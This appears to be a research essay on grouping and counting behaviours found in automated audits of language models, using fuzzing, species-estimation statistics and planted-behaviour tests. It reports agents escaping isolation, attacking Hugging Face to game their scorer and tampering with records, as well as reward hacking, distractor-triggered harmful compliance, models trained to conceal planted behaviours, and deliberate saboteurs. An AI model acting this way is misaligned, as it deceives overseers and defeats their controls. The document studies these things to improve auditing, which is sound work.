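In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a closely related result called the ugly duckling theorem. He started from a limited set of yes-or-no features and allowed any description that combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Every pair of distinguishable objects then shares the same number of descriptions. A swan and a duckling therefore have as much in common as two ducklings do, unless some descriptions count for more than others.

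Someone has to decide that a property like "it did not involve cooking" shouldn't count, even though Goodman would agree that it doesn't matter here. Quine (1969) similarly argues that defining similarity by shared properties leaves open what counts as a property. Some philosophers hold that certain properties are genuine and the rest are artificial, so that blue really is more similar to purple than to yellow. Even if they are right about colors, nobody has a list of the genuine properties of model behavior.

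The argument also applies to embeddings. Distances between embeddings give some differences more weight than others, and those weights come from how the embedding model was trained. Subject matter gets a lot of weight because it helps with tasks such as searching documents. This weighting is one of many, and it wasn't designed to separate new categories from reworded ones.

Goodman also argues that the features that make two actions the same depend on what interests the person asking. Two throws of a tennis ball against a barn door can involve quite different movements. Someone who swats a fly and is told to "do that again" can reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the gesture.

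Another of his examples matters for judges that compare findings in pairs. He describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a color, but no color appears on all three. Similarly, suppose one transcript contains flattery and a hidden mistake, a second contains a hidden mistake and an edited test, and a third contains an edited test and flattery. A judge could correctly answer that each pair has a behavior in common, but a developer who grouped the findings on that basis would have a category with no behavior common to all three.

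Similarity judgments are still useful, and can be right, once the purpose of the comparison is clear. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may compare bags by shape and color, while the pilot cares mainly about weight and the owner about the destination and whose bag it is.

A purpose can determine how finely to divide behaviors in the same way. An engineer writing a check that compares claims about tests with the log of commands needs to count C and D separately, because the check catches only C. Someone deciding whether users can trust the model's account of its work can count them as one. Once the purpose is set, the count is a matter of fact, or at least much closer to one. But developers, regulators and users have different purposes, so a search report should state the purpose along with the count.

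### One cause or one fix

Developers often want to fix the behaviors they find. That suggests treating two findings as the same behavior if one cause explains both, or if one fix removes both. If two behaviors disappear after the same change to the training data, they belong together even if their reports have no words in common.

Software engineers have used this idea for years. A fuzzer is a program that feeds altered inputs to another program until that program crashes. Fuzzers can return thousands of crashes from a few bugs, so their users face the same problem as people reading the results of a behavior search. A crash corresponds to a finding, the input to a trigger, and the bug to a category.

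Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked how well the usual counts of "unique" crashes match the number of bugs. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in C++ programs, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that their fuzzers counted as unique because each took a somewhat different path through the code. They then ran every input on 812 later versions of the tool to see which change stopped each crash.

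Nine bug fixes eliminated nearly all the crashes. 98 inputs still crashed the current version, and four stopped causing crashes after changes that had no visible connection to the problem. The fuzzers had reported more than 6,000 "unique" crashes for every bug.

The error also affected comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference far too large to be chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and chance could not be ruled out (p = 0.066). Someone comparing two behavior searches by counting distant texts could make the same mistake.

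A second common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program was running. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, far fewer than 57,000 but still about 66 per bug. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug. One rare bug, with only two crashing inputs, had no group of its own, so a user who kept one crash from each group could have discarded it. Surface measures of behavior can make the same two errors, by counting A and B separately and by grouping F with something more familiar.

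### How minimal is a fix?

The repair test also needs judgment. Klees and colleagues say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective, and they require each fix to be suitably minimal, since one large update could repair several bugs at once. They inspected every relevant change by hand. One change imported a batch of work from a related project, and they split it into five fixes, which raised their count from five bugs to nine.

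Other researchers use the test despite this weakness. *FuzzerAid* (2022), for example, describes a tool for grouping crashes and evaluates its groups against developers' patches. The CVE Program, which assigns public identifiers to security vulnerabilities, includes a version of the test in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Organizations that issue identifiers are to consider whether vulnerabilities are "Independently Fixable". If one error occurs only when another does, the two should count as one vulnerability.

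An older version, the program's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that a bug is independently fixable if someone could write a fix for it alone, whether or not anyone does. This refinement is sensible because the number of vulnerabilities would otherwise depend on how a company packaged its updates. However, the count now depends on an opinion about what a programmer could do.

That opinion is harder to form about language models. In ordinary software, a programmer can often see which lines of code a fix has to change. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering users might retrain it, remove some training data, add an instruction or filter its replies, and each of these affects a different set of behaviors.

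The number of categories among the six findings depends on which fix is tried. Suppose the model learned to tell users pleasing things because raters rewarded it. Changing the reward might remove A, B, C and D together, which gives three categories. A check that compares the model's claims with its record of actions would catch C and D but leave A and B, which gives four. A check of test runs alone would catch only C, which gives five. With the repair test, people can still disagree about how finely to divide the categories, but they can now argue about a particular fix and try it.

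### Grouping behaviors by training data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a method that looks for common causes in the training data. Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, before and after a stage of training on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one.

For each test prompt, they fed both versions' responses to the earlier model and recorded its average internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction that represents the change in behavior:

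$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar{a}(\text{new response}) - \bar{a}(\text{old response})$$

They did the same for each preference pair:

$$v_{\text{data}} = \bar{a}(\text{accepted response}) - \bar{a}(\text{rejected response})$$

If the two directions have a high cosine similarity, training on that pair should push the model toward the new behavior. Xiao and Aranguri calculated this similarity for a sample of prompts and pairs, then grouped prompts that aligned with the same training data. Prompts on different subjects can fall into the same group, as a measure of common cause should allow.

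One group contained answers with bold section titles, and another contained longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the earlier model had refused and the later one answered with detailed instructions. The matching training pairs were mislabeled, so they rewarded the harmful answer and penalized the refusal.

Within the third group, Xiao and Aranguri noticed that the model sometimes fulfilled a harmful request when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but refused the same request without it. They call this distractor-triggered compliance. The group also contained other cases of harmful compliance, so the common cause covered a broader category than the behavior they named.

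Whether the named behavior is new also depends on how broadly the categories are drawn. In a broad scheme, it belongs to the long-established category of obeying harmful requests, and the word limit is only a trigger. But a developer whose safety tests use harmful requests without a word limit has good reason to list it separately, because those tests would miss it.

To check whether training data caused the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how well they matched it, then retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 or reversing their labels. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful responses by about 63%, and reversing their labels cut it by 78%. This is good evidence that the data contributed to the behavior, because it comes from retraining and not from similarity scores alone.

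It is weaker support for the repair test. The behavior survived both fixes, so the test would have to require that a fix reduce the behavior by some chosen amount rather than remove it. The changed pairs make up about 8% of the training set, which is too much for a minimal fix. Xiao and Aranguri also retrained for only one behavior. Using their method to decide whether two findings are the same would require changing the data behind the first, retraining, and measuring how far the second falls. If both fell by similar amounts and unrelated behaviors did not change, that would be a strong reason to group the two findings.

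Even a clean result would be open to objection, because a very broad fix removes every behavior. A model that refuses all requests, for example, has none of the six. The usual answer is to require a minimal fix, but a fix can be minimal only for a particular target, and choosing that target requires first deciding which findings belong together.

One cause can also produce harms that need separate responses. Suppose that rewarding a model for passing tests taught it both to report test runs that never happened (finding C) and to edit tests (finding E). Retraining might remove both behaviors. Until then, the developer has to check the model's claims for C and restore altered files for E, and may have to warn different people about each. Conversely, two causes can produce the same harm. A model might give a rival firm's staff weaker help because of its training or because of an instruction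 in its system message, and removing one cause would leave the behavior in place if the other remained.

The test is therefore most useful when the purpose is repair. It is a poor way to count behaviors for a safety commitment, where the amount of harm may matter more than its source.

### The Hugging Face incident at two grains

A recent case shows how large the disagreement over grain can become. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which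 evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Described broadly, this is reward hacking, which is on existing lists of behaviors and has many earlier examples. A judge using such a list would be right to classify the incident as reward hacking.

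Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives reasons for a finer division. Six months earlier, the typical public example of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on long projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. Under a finer division, coordination and record tampering are arguably two new categories.

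Whether a finding counts as new depends on the reference set. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, so the coordination could have been new to the public in August but already known to OpenAI. The number of findings is also unclear, because the same events could count as one incident, 700 participating agents or several separate projects.

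The repair test can't yet show whether the behavior is a new category, because the investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or how OpenAI might correct it. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned countermeasures address its cause.

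For now, one can only compare possible fixes. Removing impossible tasks might remove the motive for much of the cheating, but agents could still cooperate against some other obstacle. Better isolation would stop agents from communicating, but each could still game its own scorer. A developer who classifies the whole incident as reward hacking might make the first change and never make the second.

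## Estimating what was missed from how often findings repeat

Once a developer has decided how finely to divide the findings and sorted them into categories, the category sizes give some evidence about what the search missed. If most categories hold a single finding, there are probably many more categories to find, whereas the next finding will probably fall into an existing category if each already holds dozens.

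Ecologists have worked on this problem for decades, because a rainforest survey never catches every insect species. They estimate how many species they missed from the ones they caught only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing, and much of its argument applies to behavior searches too. The methods need only the number of findings in each category, so they take almost no extra work once the findings are sorted, and they don't require a list of possible behaviors. The most useful method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next finding belongs to an unseen category, and it works even if the number of categories is infinite.

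### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It assumes that the n findings are independent draws from a search that doesn't change.

Take any one finding out of the set and pretend that it arrived last. It was new on arrival only if none of the other findings share its category, which means that its category is a singleton. Since any of the findings could equally well have come last, the share of findings that are singletons estimates the chance that the last one was new. With f₁ for the number of singletons, the estimate is

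$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The algebra gives the same answer. If category c has probability p_c, then n findings all miss it with probability (1 − p_c)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

$$\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n$$

The expected number of singletons is

$$\sum_c n\,p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}$$

Dividing the expected number of behaviors found exactly once by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 findings instead of n. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/n.

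Neither sum depends on how many categories exist, and both can have infinitely many terms. Lee and Böhme (2024) show in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the expected missing mass equals a series plus a remainder. The series is built from the expected numbers of categories found once, twice, three times and so on, and its first term is the Good-Turing estimate. The remainder shrinks exponentially as findings accumulate.

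### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao used singletons together with doubletons (categories found exactly twice) to estimate how many categories a sample has missed. Let f₀ be the number of unseen categories and f₂ the number of doubletons. Their expected values, with that of f₁, are

$$E[f_0]=\sum_c(1-p_c)^n,\quad E[f_1]=n\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1},\quad E[f_2]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_c p_c^2(1-p_c)^{n-2}$$

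For each category, the term in the middle sum is the square root of the product of the terms in the other two. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of such a sum can't exceed the product of the other two sums:

$$\left(\frac{E[f_1]}{n}\right)^2 \le E[f_0]\cdot\frac{2\,E[f_2]}{n(n-1)}$$

Rearranging this and replacing the expected values with the observed ones gives Chao's lower bound on the total:

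$$\text{total categories} \;\ge\; \text{categories found} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every category is equally likely. Real categories differ in likelihood, so the bound is usually below the true total. It also holds only for expected values, so a single search can overestimate the total by chance.

### Two hundred findings

Suppose a search returns 200 findings in 40 categories. Sixteen categories have one finding each, eight have two, four have three, three have four and two have five. The other seven have 8, 11, 14, 17, 22, 27 and 35.

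The missing mass is about 16/200, or 8%, so the search should need 12 or 13 more findings to reach a new category. Leaving out the factor of 199/200, Chao's bound is

$$40 + \frac{16^2}{2\times 8} = 56$$

These figures give two values for coverage. The search has found at most about 71% of the categories (40 of 56), but those categories account for about 92% of the findings it would return if it continued. The second figure is nearly always higher because the categories a search misses tend to be rare. A report that gives either figure should also state whether it is a percentage of categories or of findings.

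Both estimates depend heavily on how finely the findings are grouped, because both use the number of singletons. Suppose an engineer takes one unusual finding out of each of five large categories and gives each its own category. There are now 45 categories, 21 of them singletons. The estimated missing mass rises to 10.5% and Chao's bound to about 73, although the findings are the same.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, report a similar effect in motion-sensor data. They measure how much probability lies in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. That share rises when they divide 14 activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and movement intensity. They present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but their reported values use raw frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero and so leave out the missing mass.

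### How accurate the 8% is

McAllester and Ortiz proved a limit on the error of the Good-Turing estimate in 2003. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it to relate a model's invented facts to the facts that appear only once in its training data. In their statement of it, if M is the true missing mass, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\left|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

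At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the bound for 200 findings is about 36 percentage points, so the missing mass is guaranteed only to be between 0 and 44%. A bound of 5 points requires roughly 10,300 findings, more than most searches will confirm and sort.

This is a worst-case bound. It has to hold for every possible set of categories and probabilities, and typical errors are much smaller. Böhme cites a proof by Robbins that the mean squared error is less than 1/n, which puts the typical error at 200 findings below about 7 points. If one treats the category counts as independent, the standard error comes to

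$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}}{n}$$

or 2.8 points here. The missing mass would then probably lie between about 2% and 14%. That is precise enough to tell a search that is nearly exhausted from one that is barely under way, but not to compare two searches at 6% and 9%.

### Forecasting a longer search

A developer deciding whether to pay for more searching wants to know how many new categories it would find. Good and Toulmin published a formula for this in 1956. If the search returns s times as many additional findings as it already has, the expected number of new categories is about

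$$s f_1 - s^2 f_2 + s^3 f_3 - s^4 f_4 + \cdots$$

where f₃ is the number of categories found three times, and so on. The first term assumes that discoveries continue at the current rate. The later terms correct for the slowdown as new categories turn into repeats.

For another 200 findings, s is 1. The categories with up to five findings contribute 16 − 8 + 4 − 3 + 2 = 11, and the seven larger ones add a net 1, so the forecast is 12 new categories. This seems reasonable, since the current rate of 8% would give 16 new categories if it stayed constant.

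For another 400 findings, s is 2, and the formula breaks down. The category with 35 findings adds 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, new categories to the forecast. A category that common gives almost no information about the rare ones, but the formula gives it far more weight than all the others. Böhme cites a rule of thumb from Chao and Jost that forecasts should extend to at most twice the original sample size, which means keeping s at or below 1.

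Later statisticians, including Efron and Thisted and then Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, reduced the weights on the later terms. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use a version in which a setting k controls the reduction. It multiplies the term for categories found r times by the probability of at least r successes in k random trials, each with a 1/(s+1) chance of success. They choose k from 6, 8 and 10. Applied to the invented example, the three settings give these forecasts:

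| Additional findings | New categories, k = 6 | New categories, k = 8 | New categories, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| 20,000 | 23 | 28 | 101 |

The setting hardly matters when forecasting 400 more findings, but it changes the forecast for 20,000 more by a factor of more than four. Categories that take 20,000 findings to appear have probabilities of around one in 10,000, so a sample of 200 will usually contain few or none of them. Smoothing makes the forecast less erratic, but it can't add information that isn't in the sample.

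### Knowledge that models have not shown

Li and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate to 100 times their sample to estimate how much language models know but haven't shown. To count theorems, they asked a model to name 20 at a time, in up to 30,000 requests. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics sites, and counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. They forecast that 100 times as many answers would raise ChatGPT-4o's total from 702 theorems to 1,189, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 1,432 to 1,706.

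They conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but only 15 of the 36 ratios in their main results are 50% or lower.

Some of the estimates also contradict each other. Li and colleagues estimate each model's mathematical knowledge once for names that include the word "theorem" and once for a wider set that also includes lemmas, laws and formulas. The wider total can't be smaller, but the estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 515 theorems and only 478 items in the wider set. The same problem occurs with DeepSeek-V3's theorems and with one model's diseases, so three of 18 such comparisons give impossible results. The observed counts never have this problem, so the extrapolation is probably at fault.

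The study is still the closest precedent for behavior searches in one respect. Li and colleagues had to decide which differently worded outputs counted as the same item before they could estimate anything, as a developer sorting findings must. They could use web pages and a medical database to decide, but no such reference exists for behaviors.

### Why the total stays unknown

Better formulas won't make estimates of the total number of categories reliable. Suppose one target model has 56 categories of behavior, and a second has the same 56 plus a million others whose probabilities add up to 0.01%. A search of the second model that returns 200 findings has a 98% chance of including none of the extra million. Its results then look just like results from the first model, so no calculation based on them can reliably tell 56 categories from 1,000,056.

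The missing masses of the two models differ by only about 0.01 percentage points. This is why one can estimate the missing mass, but not the total number of categories, without any assumption about rare categories. The data can support a lower bound on the total, such as Chao's, but an upper bound requires information beyond the data.

One way to get an upper bound on the number of unseen categories is to assume that no category is rarer than some minimum. If every category has a probability of at least 0.1%, a missing mass of 8% means there can be at most 80 unseen categories. If the minimum is 0.001%, there can be up to 8,000. An ecologist may be able to defend a minimum, because a species needs a certain number of individuals to survive. A minimum is hard to justify for a language model, which could have a behavior that appears only when a user mentions one particular company in one particular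 language.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

Böhme treats each input a fuzzer generates as an animal caught in a survey, and the input's path through the program as the animal's species. In his main example, the fuzzer AFL runs for a week on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. Readers can use his figures to check the estimates against what the fuzzer later found.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Singletons | Doubletons | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated total paths |
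|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

The Good-Turing estimates fit the observed discovery rate well. Between hours 12 and 24, the fuzzer found about 150 new paths in 61 million inputs, or roughly 2.5 per million. This rate lies between the estimates for the start and end of the period, as expected if the rate was falling.

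The estimated totals, which come from Chao's formula, did worse. By the 24-hour estimate, the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths, and Böhme suggests that the user should probably stop there. That estimate left only about 100 paths to find, but the fuzzer found about 300 more over the next six days. Measured against the final estimate of 5,408 paths, coverage at 24 hours was 94%. Böhme's figure of only two percentage points gained in the extra six days compares percentages of two different totals. Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, so dividing by it overstates coverage whenever the bound is below the true number.

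*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines 12 other formulas for estimating the total, which suggests that testers haven't settled on one.

Böhme's method divides by the number of inputs the fuzzer generated, including those that didn't cause a crash. A behavior search can likewise divide by the number of transcripts instead of the number of findings. If the 200 findings in the example came from 5,000 transcripts, the chance that the next finding belongs to a new category is 8%, but the chance that the next transcript contains a new category is 16/5,000, or about 0.3%. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more transcripts.

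He also shows that if the fuzzer has found no bugs so far, the missing mass for paths is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because such an input would have to take a new path. Similarly, a finding that is new at a coarse grain is also new at any finer grain that only subdivides the coarse categories. A developer who can't decide between two such grains can use the finer one and treat the result (10.5% in the example) as a cautious figure for both.

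### When the search adapts

All these estimates assume that the probabilities stay the same throughout the search, but most good searches change them on purpose. AFL keeps any input that reaches a new path and goes on altering it, which makes neighboring paths more likely. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme forecast that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. It had covered 83.3%, and he attributes the jump to adaptive sampling.

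Eight of his 11 forecasts were within one percentage point, and the two worst both started from the ten-minute mark. He argues that the bias shrinks over time because the search changes less as discoveries slow down. This is plausible for a fuzzer that runs hundreds of millions of inputs, but a behavior search with a few hundred findings may never get past the early stage, when the bias is largest.

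The bias can go in either direction. A searcher that follows up on its successes will return many variations of known behaviors, which leaves few singletons and makes the missing mass look too small. A searcher told to avoid repeats will return mostly singletons, which makes the missing mass look too large. In Lu and colleagues' capability search, the archive accepted only tasks that the judge considered new. If the judge had made no mistakes, every stored task would have been a singleton and the estimated missing mass would have been 100%, however little was left to find. A developer who wants to use these methods has to keep and sort the repeats too.

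Running the same scenario several times also distorts the counts. If a researcher runs each Petri seed five times, a category that only one seed can produce may turn up five times and so not count as a singleton. It is better to count how many seeds produced each category. Ecologists have versions of the estimators for this kind of data, which they use when they record only whether a species was present at each site.

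*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests a correction modeled on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from ecology, though testers would still have to develop it. That estimator weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample, so a finding that adaptation had made four times as likely would count a quarter as much. These weights would be difficult to calculate for a searcher built on a language model, because nobody knows how much each stored finding changes the probability of the next. The paper also suggests a simpler approach, which is to check forecasts against later results as testing continues. A developer could make a forecast after 100 findings and see whether it holds at 200.

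### Searches that learn from their discoveries

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) mathematically analyzes searches that retrain the model on what they find. In each round, the model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the accepted ones join an archive that changes what the model generates next.

They point out that Good-Turing measures the wrong thing in such a search. Applied to the latest batch, it estimates the chance that another draw would differ from everything in that batch, but a developer wants to know the chance that it would differ from everything found since the search began. If 16 findings in a batch of 200 each appeared only once, the estimate would be 8%, even if all 16 had been in the archive for months.

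They also prove that feedback can prevent a search from ever finding a behavior it could have found at the start. Suppose an unfound behavior has a 1% chance of appearing in the first round, and each round of retraining at least halves that chance because the searcher favors its earlier successes. With one draw per round, the chances add up to no more than 2%, so the search has at least a 98% chance of never finding the behavior, however long it runs. If the searcher ends up repeating a few successes, singletons will also become rare, and the search will look complete.

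In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, the remedy is to pull the searcher back toward a fixed starting distribution at every round. Anything that distribution can produce then keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original probability. Rahn and colleagues' search for character violations does something similar by drawing some of its queries from randomly chosen descriptions. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model is stylized and doesn't describe how neural networks train, so the theorem shows that this kind of lock-in is possible but not how common it is.

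Even without lock-in, discoveries get more expensive. If the probability of the j-th most common category is proportional to

$$j^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha>1$$

then the number of draws needed to find D categories grows in proportion to D^α. With α = 2, a search that found 40 categories in 200 findings would need about 800 findings to reach 80 categories and 3,200 to reach 160. If there are infinitely many categories, the count never levels off, although the missing mass keeps falling.

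False alarms become a bigger problem at the same time. Suppose half of a searcher's candidates are invalid and the check wrongly confirms 2% of those. Once only 1% of all candidates are both valid and new, about half of the apparent discoveries will be false, even if the check never rejects a real one. Misfiled findings can also inflate the number of singletons.

*NOVA* also includes a simple way to estimate the quantity developers want, the share of the searcher's further findings that would belong to categories missing from the archive. The developer freezes the searcher, draws a fresh batch, and calculates this share for the batch. If six of 200 findings in the batch belong to missing categories, the estimate is 3%. The earlier findings don't have to be independent draws, because they are used only to determine which categories have already been found.

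This estimate also comes with a much better guarantee. Each finding in the fresh batch is either new to the archive or not, so a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. At 95% confidence, it limits the error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 200}} \approx 0.096$$

or just under 10 percentage points, compared with 36 for the Good-Turing guarantee at the same sample size. The drawback is the cost of 200 findings that the searcher can't learn from until the batch is complete. For most behavior searches, this seems a price worth paying.

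### Applying the estimates to behaviors

None of these works estimates the missing mass for behaviors that an automated search has discovered in a language model, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Böhme counts program paths, Li and colleagues count facts and other outputs, and Pal and colleagues count sensor readings and hospital diagnoses. Among the behavior searches, the closest measure is the acceptance rate at the end of Lu and colleagues' search, which resembles the fresh-batch estimate except that the searcher kept adapting and the judge's error rate is unknown.

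Jones and colleagues have already sorted their agents' harmful runs into categories, so a first Good-Turing estimate would only require counting the categories that contain a single run. The estimate would be rough, because their system keeps rewriting its requests, so the runs are not independent draws from a fixed search.

Any such figure would apply only to the searcher that produced the findings, with the instructions it had. In Ma and colleagues' search for harmful texts, for example, an estimate of the missing mass would presumably have been low once new topics had almost stopped appearing, yet the target model could still write about many topics that the search had missed. Repeats within one search can't reveal such a gap, but a second searcher might, and ecologists have a method called capture-recapture for comparing two samples of the same population.

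## Testing a search with planted behaviors and a second searcher

A developer who deliberately trains a behavior into a model knows that a search of that model should find it, and can count a report that omits it as a miss. This is the most direct measure of what a search overlooks, whereas an empty category on a list may only mean that the target doesn't behave that way. The developer can also read the transcripts to see why the search failed. The searcher may never have triggered the behavior, or the target may have shown it plainly and the judge model overlooked it.

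### Error seeding

Software testers used this idea in the 1970s under the name error seeding. It came from SAGE, a US air defense system that put artificial aircraft on its operators' radar screens to keep them alert and measure their performance. In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested similarly hiding known errors in programs, and Harlan Mills of IBM soon used the idea to estimate how many real errors remain.

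If testers find s of S planted errors, along with n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

$$N \approx n \cdot \frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose a program contains 20 planted errors, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. They found 75% of the planted errors, so they probably found about 75% of the real ones too. That implies about 40 real errors in total, with about ten still to find.

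The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. Weinberg conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as SAGE could imitate an aircraft.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, applied the idea to language models. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one per copy. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another expresses skepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

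The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing how a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behavior in evaluations. During the audit, a system message told every target model that it was PRISM-4. All the targets showed their behaviors more strongly than the original Llama did.

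Some of the models readily revealed their planted behavior when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated system to elicit these admissions, then had a language model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning, and another with KTO, which also penalizes the original admissions. The KTO models revealed less. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gives four versions of each behavior, or 56 models in total.

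The searcher is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the target has a planted behavior, but not which one. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. The search succeeds if a judge model marks any of the ten as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

By default, the agent can only chat with the target. Three of the extra tools let it force the first words of a reply, have the target write the user's next message, or have the target continue raw text outside the chat format. Each of these tools also has a batch version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Other tools read or alter the target's internal activations.

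| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents and then learned to conceal it through supervised training. The rate was only 22.2% for models that had learned the behavior from demonstrations and then learned to conceal it through KTO.

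The best tool, which had the model continue raw text in batches, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds of document-trained model. These models had learned from raw text that described their behavior, so asking them to continue raw text probably leads them to reproduce some of that description. A behavior that emerged from ordinary training might not be described in any training document. The 58% therefore partly reflects how the behaviors were trained into the models.

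The scoring is also generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the agent is told that there is something to find. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same agent to look for planted preferences, such as a liking for owls, and also tells it that the behavior is a preference. This setup is reasonable for comparing methods, but the success rates wouldn't apply to a search without such hints.

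AuditBench shows more about why searches miss things. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy, a mistake that more transcripts would not have fixed.

### Other audits of planted behaviors

In an earlier test, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that rate replies during training, even if users would dislike the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. They also cite a 2025 audit of models that deliberately underperformed on tests, in which auditors could not identify those models from their inputs and outputs alone.

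Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

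The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated system's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The detection rate from the same transcripts was therefore 100% for the researcher and 33% for the system. The system had flagged individual cases of sabotage by the other two saboteurs, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of misbehavior.

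The audit was easier than a real one in some ways. The researcher knew to look for sabotage, and the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose a search finds 10 of 14 planted behaviors, or 71%. Even if the 14 were a random sample of natural behaviors, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

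$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a search finds 10 of 14 planted behaviors, the 95% Wilson interval for the share it finds runs from about 45% to 88%. The result can't distinguish a search that misses half of all behaviors from one that misses one in seven. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take more than 300 planted behaviors.

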